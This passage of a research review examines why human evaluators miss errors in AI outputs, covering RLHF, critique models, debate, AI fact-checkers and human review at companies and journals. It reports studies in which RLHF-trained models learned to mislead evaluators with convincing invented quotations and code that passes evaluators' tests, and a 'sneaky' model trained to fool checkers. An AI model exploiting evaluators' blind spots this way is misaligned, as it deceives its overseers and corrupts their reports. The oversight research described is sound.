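Evaluators also miss errors when the evidence is available. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to answer either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions checked the answers for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

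| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by errors in the reverse of the correct order. A developer who chose the style with the fewest reported errors would have picked the assertive one, which actually had the most. The researchers sampled only about 60 answers in each style, and the researchers knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

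Many of the missed errors were probably effort-limited. Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Checking whether an answer misstates the request is even easier, because the request is on the same screen. But crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, look for seven kinds of error in each answer, and look up any facts.

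A separate group rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings correlated strongly with how assertive the answers sounded (0.68). This may be because better answers sound more confident, but a reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to reward confidence itself. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

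### Training a model on hurried judgments

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot errors on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier. It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem from the APPS set. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

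Training on people's verdicts directly would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used three automatic substitutes:

- A reward model for reading that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages.
- A general reward model fitted to choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models.
- For programs, a reward for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This substitute agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

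Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience, and had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed people who performed badly or worked carelessly in a trial round.

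Wen and colleagues paid reading evaluators $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They paid programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence. Evaluators therefore had a good reason to be right but little reason to admit doubt. A programming evaluator with probability $p$ of being right could expect $1 + 8p$ dollars at full confidence and $2 + 2p$ at 75%, so claiming full confidence paid better even with a 50% chance of being right. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities.

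Training raised approval but hardly changed how often the outputs were right.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approvals among wrong outputs, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

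The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, because 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained.

The models' errors changed after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The untrained programming model often made mistakes that evaluators knew to look for, such as reading past the end of a list, and its wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One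 passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but was much harder to reject than the untrained model's attempt at the same problem, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on reading the code.

Evaluators tried at least as hard on the trained model's outputs as on the untrained model's. They wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs and spent an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the untrained model's. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both models.

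This shows that evaluators made more errors with the same effort, but it does not rule out that more time would have helped. The evaluators answering reading questions had used all their time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Someone who has read the passage can easily spot an invented quotation, and untimed readers of QuALITY passages had rarely chosen a wrong answer. A twenty-minute limit would therefore probably have prevented many of the false approvals on reading questions.

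The programming results are harder to interpret. With another half hour, evaluators could have written more tests, but someone who doesn't think of the unusual input that breaks a program can write many tests without finding the fault. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different skill, so their results can't show which of these errors were effort-limited and which were ability-limited.

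### A dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that problems in the experiment's code may explain much of the result. They agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF does so.

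Chandna and colleagues' main objection is that, during training on the reading task, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the shortened stories, and it judged that in 86% to 89% of cases they no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. If a model can't work out the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can increase the reward only by making the answers sound better. When they repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

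They then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and required the model to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to over 70%, compared with about 50% after the original training.

Restoring the full story seems to explain most of this gain. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike in the original setup, however, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions also made a difference. The researchers lacked the computing power to separate their effects.

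For the programs, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. These limits might have encouraged the dense, tangled code that evaluators struggled to read. They didn't retrain the programming model, but would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of that result.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design. They withheld the article from the reward model to imitate a person who doesn't have time to check a long article. They also pointed out that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They had never instructed the model to deceive, they said, or rewarded it for deception as such. They added that whether a behaviour counts as intended is a matter of degree.

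The reply is only partly convincing. The human evaluators couldn't read the whole passage in three minutes, but unlike the reward model, they could search it for a suspicious quotation. Cutting the story that the model itself reads prevents the model from learning to answer correctly, rather than imitating a hurried evaluator. This could explain why correctness hardly changed.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study, so the original evaluators' errors are still evidence about people. Those evaluators approved more wrong outputs when the model had been trained to sound right. Nobody has measured how people would judge the wrong answers that remained after the corrected training.

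For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the model for correct answers. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This supports their view that flaws in the reward, rather than training in general, made the errors harder to spot.

### How training changes the mix of errors

Accuracy and the rate of false approval can rise together, because training on a reviewer's approvals can remove the errors the reviewer finds and leave the ones the reviewer misses.

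Suppose that 60 of a model's first 100 outputs are right. Of the 40 wrong ones, 20 have an error visible at a glance, 12 have one that takes twenty minutes to find, and 8 have one the evaluator could never find. The evaluator approves 20% of the outputs whose errors they have the time and skill to find, and 90% of all the others. After each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce the mix of outputs the evaluator approved. The table shows the mix per 100 outputs after three rounds with a hurried evaluator, who can find only the errors visible at a glance, and with one who takes twenty minutes per output.

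| Outputs | Before training | After training with a hurried evaluator | After training with a twenty-minute evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 75 | 88 |
| Wrong, visible at a glance | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, takes twenty minutes to find | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong, never found | 8 | 10 | 12 |

With the hurried evaluator, the model improves from 60% to 75% correct. But the share of wrong outputs that this evaluator approves rises from 55% to 89%, even though the evaluator is no worse at the job and the model hasn't learned new ways to mislead. The number of false approvals stays at about 22 per 100 outputs. A higher rate of false approval can therefore accompany real improvement, so it's important to know both how many outputs are wrong and how many of those are approved.

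An error can be hard to spot without being ability-limited. After training with the hurried evaluator, twenty minutes of checking would still catch 15 of the 25 remaining errors. A developer who compared two minutes of review with four might see no difference in accuracy, because training had already removed every error that a short look could catch. After training with the twenty-minute evaluator, extra time would not help, because the only errors left are ones that this evaluator can't find.

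Training can also produce errors that were rare or absent at the start, such as a convincing invented statistic, which makes the outcome worse than in the table. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points out that systematic evaluator errors give a model an incentive to fit them. An evaluator who is occasionally distracted approves a few bad outputs of every kind, which adds noise but doesn't favour any particular error much. An evaluator who never opens links consistently rewards links that look real, so even a purely effort-limited habit can shape what a model learns.

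### Tests of the mechanism

A direct test would be to train a model on hurried judgments and then see whether people with more time could find the remaining errors. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with human evaluators. The closest is an earlier study, Kirchner and Chen's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). It trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions to school maths problems that a small checking model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker. People with limited time then checked solutions from different stages of training. As training went on, they judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately.

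Errors selected to fool a small model also fooled people in a hurry, even though no people took part in the training. But Kirchner and Chen rewarded the sneaky model specifically for answers that were both wrong and convincing, which ordinary RLHF doesn't do. Most adults could also find a mistake in school maths eventually, so many of the missed errors were probably effort-limited.

More recent work has measured related effects without testing whether people can find the errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a set of shopping conversations, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results show that responses can win more approval while becoming less honest, but an attentive reader might still notice much of this language.

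*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an experiment that used an AI judge instead of a person. As a model trained against the judge, the judge approved more of the model's answers, but their accuracy stayed flat. When told to reason step by step, perhaps the nearest equivalent to giving a person more time, the judge still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. It is unknown whether the same is true of people, since a person with more time can open a source or run a program as well as think longer.

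Researchers could run an inexpensive version of the missing test by taking wrong outputs that Wen and colleagues' model produced before and after training and randomly giving new evaluators 3, 20 or 60 minutes to check each one. If the gap in false approvals between the two sets of outputs closed as the time increased, training would mainly have selected for errors that take longer to find. If the gap remained at 60 minutes, training would have selected for errors that these evaluators couldn't find at all.

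## Records of review at work

Companies, journals and test developers review work every day, and some have published how long their reviewers took and which errors they caught. These records show people working under ordinary deadlines, for longer than most experiments last. But reviewers usually choose how long to spend, and nobody knows how many errors the work contained.

### Product ads with and without AI findings

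Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe how the company Anoki reviews 15-second video ads that its software generates from online shop listings. The videos often get the product slightly wrong. In one ad, a smartwatch strap's dark blue buckle appeared bright silver. In another, a suitcase had wheels sticking out beside its lock.

Reviewers compare each of an ad's four or five scenes with the shop's catalogue photos and mark the product right or wrong. They can replay a scene as often as they like. AI models have already looked for defects, and reviewers accept or reject each finding.

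Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 ads with these findings on screen. Two people, whom Agarwaal and colleagues call R1 and R2, later reviewed 60 of the ads with the findings hidden. R1 had never seen the ads, while R2 had reviewed them with the findings two weeks earlier.

Without the findings, the two reviewers on average marked the product wrong on 26% of the 280 scenes. With the findings, a majority of reviewers marked it wrong on 58%. A majority verdict isn't quite comparable with an average of individuals, but R2 alone also marked the product wrong more often with the findings (57%) than without them (19%).

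The unaided reviewers may have stopped too soon, since their reviews took a median of 2.9 minutes, compared with 4.1 for the aided ones. To check this, Agarwaal and colleagues looked only at unaided reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes. In these, reviewers marked 35% of scenes, while the aided majority marked 65% on the same ads. This 30-point gap is almost the same as the 31-point gap across all 60 ads. The aided figure was also higher than it was across all 60 ads, so the slower reviews probably covered ads with more visible defects, which would explain some of the rise from 26% to 35% in the unaided figure.

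This suggests a limit that longer reviews did not remove, but the timing data have a serious flaw. The clock started when the reviewer answered the first question, which was about the product, so the recorded time leaves out watching the ad and deciding whether the product looked right. A review could have taken over four minutes because the reviewer was unsure about the captions. Reviewers also chose their own pace, which can hide the benefit of extra time, as it can in radiology records. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if reviewers had to study the product for longer.

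### Fading attention

R2's unaided reviews became much faster, and R2 marked fewer defects.

| R2's reviews | First 20 ads | Middle 20 ads | Last 20 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, findings hidden | 4.4 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Scenes marked wrong, findings hidden | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| Scenes marked wrong on the same ads, findings shown | 61% | 50% | 59% |

The bottom row makes it unlikely that the last ads just had fewer defects. R2 seems to have put in less effort as the work went on, so some of the later misses were probably effort-limited.

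However, fading attention explains little of the difference that the AI findings made. If R2 had kept marking 25% of scenes throughout, instead of averaging 19%, that would still have been far below the 57% that R2 marked with the findings. Even on the first 20 ads, when R2 was taking the longest, the gap was 36 points.

R1 also sped up, from 4.3 minutes per review to 2.5, but marked 31%, 37% and 30% of scenes in the three groups of ads. R1 may have become more efficient with practice, as the timed readers in QuALITY seem to have done. A company that monitored only review times would have had the same worry about both people, though a reviewer who speeds up isn't necessarily becoming careless.

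The evidence for fading comes from one person, and Agarwaal and colleagues added that analysis after seeing the results. They had planned the main comparison between aided and unaided marks in advance.

### Defects that reviewers accept once shown

Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about product defects. When the AI missed a product defect that a reviewer marked, the other reviewers of that scene usually missed it too. Only one person marked the defect in 26 of 29 such cases, compared with 30 of the 260 cases in which the AI had flagged the defect.

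The reviewers seem to have missed these errors because it was hard to know where to look. A lack of evidence or specialist knowledge doesn't easily explain the misses, since the catalogue photos were on screen in both conditions and anyone can compare the colour of two buckles. Whether the misses were effort-limited therefore depends on how much time the company could give reviewers to search.

At the $20 an hour that Agarwaal and colleagues assume, a 4.1-minute aided review costs about $1.40. Nobody tested whether a 20-minute review would be enough, but it would cost about $6.70 per 15-second ad, and the company wants an ad for every product in a catalogue.

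Reviewers may also have agreed with the AI too readily. On a separate set of 120 scenes, people who hadn't seen the AI's output found 29 with a defective product. The AI flagged 26 of these, but also 30 of the 91 clean scenes, so only 46% of its flags were right. If a similar share were right in the main set, reviewers who accepted 75% of the findings would have accepted many false ones.

The share of correct flags depends on how many scenes are defective, which nobody knows for the main set. Suppose the AI was as good at telling defective scenes from clean ones there as on the separate set. It flagged 68% of scenes in the 60 ads, so the defective share $\pi$ would satisfy

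$$0.90\,\pi + 0.33\,(1 - \pi) = 0.68$$

which gives about 62%. Roughly four in five flags would then be right, and the unaided reviewers would have missed more than half of the defective scenes. But if only 24% of scenes were defective, as in the separate set, more than half of the aided majority's marks would be wrong. The unaided reviewers would then have marked about the right number of scenes.

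The overlap between R1's and R2's unaided marks gives another rough estimate of how many scenes had defects. R1 marked about 92 scenes and R2 about 53. Their level of agreement, only a little better than chance, implies that they both marked about 27 scenes, which is about 29% of R1's. If all the marks were right and R2 was equally likely to notice any defect, R2's 53 scenes would also be about 29% of all the defective scenes. That would put the total at roughly 180, or 65% of all scenes.

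This estimate is close to the 62% from the first method, but it is imprecise. The uncertainty in the agreement score alone means it could be anywhere from about 50% to over 90%. Mistaken marks would make the estimate too high, while defects that are easy for everyone to see would make it too low.

Other details suggest that reviewers were not just following the AI. They rejected 153 of its 187 findings about mispronounced words. They accepted findings of garbled text on a product in 90% of their votes, but findings of errors in shape, colour, logo or markings in only 61%. The 46% figure may also be too low. The people who labelled the separate set worked without AI findings, and Agarwaal and colleagues note that such labellers miss subtle defects, so some of the AI's apparent false alarms could be real defects.

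However, the software let reviewers accept a finding and record the defect with one click, whereas an unaided reviewer had to notice the problem and then select the scene. R2 may also have tried less hard when reviewing the same ads a second time, although remembering the earlier findings should have helped.

The study is therefore evidence of a large gap between what reviewers mark alone and what they mark with help, but it doesn't establish exactly how many errors they miss. Only two people worked without the findings, and Agarwaal and colleagues were studying their own company's ads and review system. They recommend a larger study in which more reviewers work both with and without the findings. Controlled trials of AI help, which come later, address the risk of over-trust better.

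### Three hours on a journal article

Peer reviewers of scientific papers have much more time. Black, van Rooyen and colleagues (1998), in *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, studied reviews of papers submitted to the medical journal BMJ. Editors and the papers' authors rated each review. Ratings rose with the time reviewers spent, up to about three hours, after which more time brought no further improvement.

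This looks like an accuracy curve that reaches its ceiling, but it plots a quality rating instead of a count of errors. An editor might give a good rating to a clear and constructive report that missed a fatal flaw in the statistics.

The two measures seem to be related. In *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts*, Callaham and colleagues (1998) found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did. The plateau that Black and colleagues observed might therefore reflect a plateau in the number of flaws reviewers catch, though ratings could also level off while reviewers continue to find a few more errors.

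A plateau at three hours would be consistent with an ability limit. By then, a reviewer has probably read the paper several times and made most of the checks they know how to make. In Black and colleagues' data, training in epidemiology or statistics was the only reviewer characteristic associated with higher ratings from both editors and authors. More rereading wouldn't supply that training or give a reviewer access to raw data that the authors hadn't submitted.

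But reviewers chose how long to spend, so the plateau could also reflect differences between papers or between reviewers. The three-hour figure usefully describes typical reviews at one journal in the 1990s, but it doesn't establish that a particular reviewer would gain nothing from a fourth hour.

### An exam that reviewers checked in minutes

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models. Its reviewers had much less time than journal reviewers, and later checks of the questions suggest what they missed.

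*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. Each question came with an answer and a rationale, a written explanation of why the answer is right. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, kept only questions that leading models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed about 13,000 of these. The instructions suggested three to five minutes per question, and reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes.

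The time limit was understandable. Reviewing every question once would take about 1,100 hours at five minutes each, and 13,000 at an hour each. But choosing questions that models failed made careful checking more important. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the difficulty test.

Even a low rate of wrong official answers among submissions could therefore become a high rate among the questions that reached reviewers. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to find questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. If 3% of all attempts had a wrong official answer and the models failed every one of those, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached reviewers.

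In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading in light of published research. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

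The exam's organisers arrived at a lower figure than FutureHouse. The version of their paper published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. The figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's, when an answer counted as disputed if even one expert disagreed with it.

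Some of the difference came from evidence that only one reviewer knew about. In several cases, this evidence, such as a decades-old paper, settled whether the official answer was right. A specialist working alone could therefore reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one.

The organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, and auditors, organisers and the questions' writers discussed disputed answers until they agreed. The organisers used the results to correct or remove questions, then repeated the process with another 200. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 20%. The estimate also depends on the writers' participation, which could correct an auditor's misunderstanding but could also let a writer defend a bad question.

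A later correction covered every question. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, combined specialists' checks with repeated attempts by AI models. They sorted the 2,500 questions as follows:

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

These figures don't mean that 73% of the official answers were wrong, because some revisions corrected only the rationale or the formatting, and Zhai and colleagues marked questions uncertain when they lacked the expertise to judge them. Among the biology and medicine questions they revised or marked uncertain, they judged 38% of the official answers wrong. If such questions were as common in that field as in the whole exam, about 28% of all the field's official answers would be wrong, close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology together.

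AI models scored about 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions after the problem or answer was revised. This suggests that many of the original answers were wrong, but it isn't entirely independent evidence, because models had also helped with the checking, though specialists made the final decisions.

Many of the original reviewers' misses were probably effort-limited, since someone who could check a long derivation in an hour often can't do it in five minutes. But the later checks also involved more people, AI tools and literature searches, so they don't show how many errors the same reviewers would have found with more time but no other help.

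Other questions remained unsettled after much longer checks. The reasons Zhai and colleagues list include unresolved disagreement between experts and the need for outside references. The exam's organisers point out that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which others may be unable to confirm from published work. If the only evidence for an answer is an unpublished experiment, even a reviewer with unlimited time to read would lack the evidence to check it without repeating the experiment or obtaining its records.

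## Experiments that give evaluators help instead of time

People who miss an error may still recognise it once someone points it out, as the ad reviewers seem to have done when AI findings appeared on their screens. Researchers have tested this by having people judge the same kind of material with and without a model's help. If the help raises accuracy without lengthening the review, the improvement came from the help rather than from extra time, though extra time might have worked too.

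In the colchicine example, pointing to the two conflicting passages would reduce the crowdworker's effort, explaining the drug interaction might make up for their lack of expertise, and a verified extract from the hospital's dataset would provide the evidence they lack.

### Critiques of summaries

A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique short summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some of the summaries came from people who had planted a flaw that would be hard to detect.

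Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when shown up to eight of the model's critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Labellers had no time limit, and the critiques hardly changed how long they took.

This appears to be the 2022 experiment that Casper and colleagues cited. Labellers were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some may have skipped the part that exposed the flaw. The passages were very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long and mostly needed no special knowledge, so the critiques probably helped by pointing to places that labellers had overlooked. Labellers might have found the same flaws by reading the full passage, in which case many of the misses were effort-limited.

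Labellers might also have accepted whatever the model suggested. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge each critique. The writers considered 71% of critiques valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't. The proportion was about the same, but labellers with help listed more flaws, which implies that valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

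### Critiques of code

Reviewers worked for much longer in a later OpenAI experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to review each piece of model-written code. They could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, they caught substantially fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. The people who planted the bugs were told to pick ones that a critic sometimes missed, so the choice of bugs didn't favour the critic.

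After reading the contractors' reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the difference, in order of importance: the reviews were shorter, the contractors lacked some knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and some bugs were hard to spot. The shorter reviews had fewer comments but didn't necessarily take less time, since someone could spend most of an hour understanding a program and then report only one problem. The missing knowledge looks like an expertise gap, although a contractor with a manual might have learned some of it in another hour.

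Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than reviews CriticGPT wrote alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by filtering. The contractors set their own pace, so the comparison doesn't control for time.

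McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of critiques, because the answers the critic flagged were probably worse than average. It still shows that false approvals had entered real training data, and that another person would agree that many of them were errors once a critic described the problem.

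### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Experiments on debate create an evidence gap by hiding the source material from the judge, whereas labellers and contractors could see what they were judging. The judge gets a hard question from QuALITY, a reading test, and must choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one without seeing the story. Two debaters who can see the story each argue for a different answer, and they can reveal short quotes that the software checks against the text.

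Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo. The table shows how often human judges were right.

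| What the judge had | Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | Not tested | 60% |
| One adviser | 74% | 78% |
| A debate | 84% | 88% |
| The whole story (estimate) | About 92.5% | At least 89% |

Debate didn't take more of the judge's time than consultancy. Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats. Michael and colleagues let judges stop when they wanted but deducted a little from their score for each extra round, and debates were about two thirds as long as consultancies.

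The debaters gave judges much of the evidence they lacked by choosing what to quote. In the human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Advisers in the consultancies revealed more, 5.8%, but a dishonest adviser could leave out the passage that mattered, which an opposing debater has a strong incentive to quote. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

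Judges also trusted single advisers too much. Michael and colleagues scored each verdict as

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −1.24 with a human adviser, despite being right 74% of the time, because confident mistakes are expensive. Someone who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3 before the charge for extra rounds. With human debaters, the average was −0.89.

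Some effort-limited errors remained. In 38% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 33%, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer their new reasoning. Requiring one more round might prevent some of these errors.

The advantage of debate also depends on how well the debaters argue. When Michael and colleagues used an early version of GPT-4, judges were right about equally often with a debate (78%) and with an adviser (80%), partly because the model was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and using the one that another model rated most convincing. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate.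 This is encouraging for debate because training on approval also tends to make models more persuasive.

But the judges in these experiments lacked evidence only because the researchers withheld the story from them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified quotes. Without verified quotes, a debater could invent a plot that supported the wrong answer, and the judge could not check it.

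People judging a fictional story start with no opinion about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did among judges with mainstream views who started and ended with the wrong answer.

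### Evidence without a verdict

Evaluators who can search for evidence themselves may need a different kind of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to check sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. Different groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of this work.

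They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right on only 60.5% of these, a lower accuracy than people had without help. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the sentences the fact-checker got right and the ones it got wrong. The 45% is a rough calculation from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
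|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped people when the fact-checker was right and misled them when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned about this over-reliance, suggesting that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Quotes alone helped less when the fact-checker was right but did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

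The difference is clearer when each rating is scored by whether it agrees with the fact-checker's verdict, whether or not the person saw that verdict. $d'$ then measures how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. Unaided people agreed with 71.3% of the right verdicts and 38.5% of the wrong ones, a $d'$ of about 0.85. With quotes, $d'$ rose to about 1.18. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, it was only about 0.95, because they agreed more with both right and wrong verdicts.

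The evidence for quotes is not very strong. The 6-point gain had a p-value of 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. People also set their own pace, so the groups may have spent different amounts of time on each sentence.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people were not trying hard enough. They offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance. The bonus may have helped on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong. As in other payment experiments, people may already have been trying hard.

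Practice made more difference. Across all 1,918 sentences, unaided people's average accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round of the study to 82.7% in the last, after many of them had gained experience with the task. By then, quotes no longer detectably helped on the difficult sentences, and showing people the fact-checker's complete output made them less accurate. This suggests that many of the early errors came from a lack of fact-checking skill, which either quotes or practice could partly make up for.

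A developer can also use AI to decide where people should spend their time. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of the full set. Using a majority vote of people for the 280 low-confidence sentences raised this to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people had quotes. People had to check only about 15% of the sentences, which would leave much more time for each. But Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, and some of the people with quotes had already practised.

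### Finding facts in court filings

Specialist documents are a harder test of whether quotes save time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies debt cases in which a company asks a Los Angeles court to rule against someone who hasn't responded. Each case has about 55 pages of filings and must meet seven requirements, such as evidence for the date of the last payment.

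The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict, an explanation, and quotes or tables that students could open on the original page. Both groups had up to ten minutes per case.

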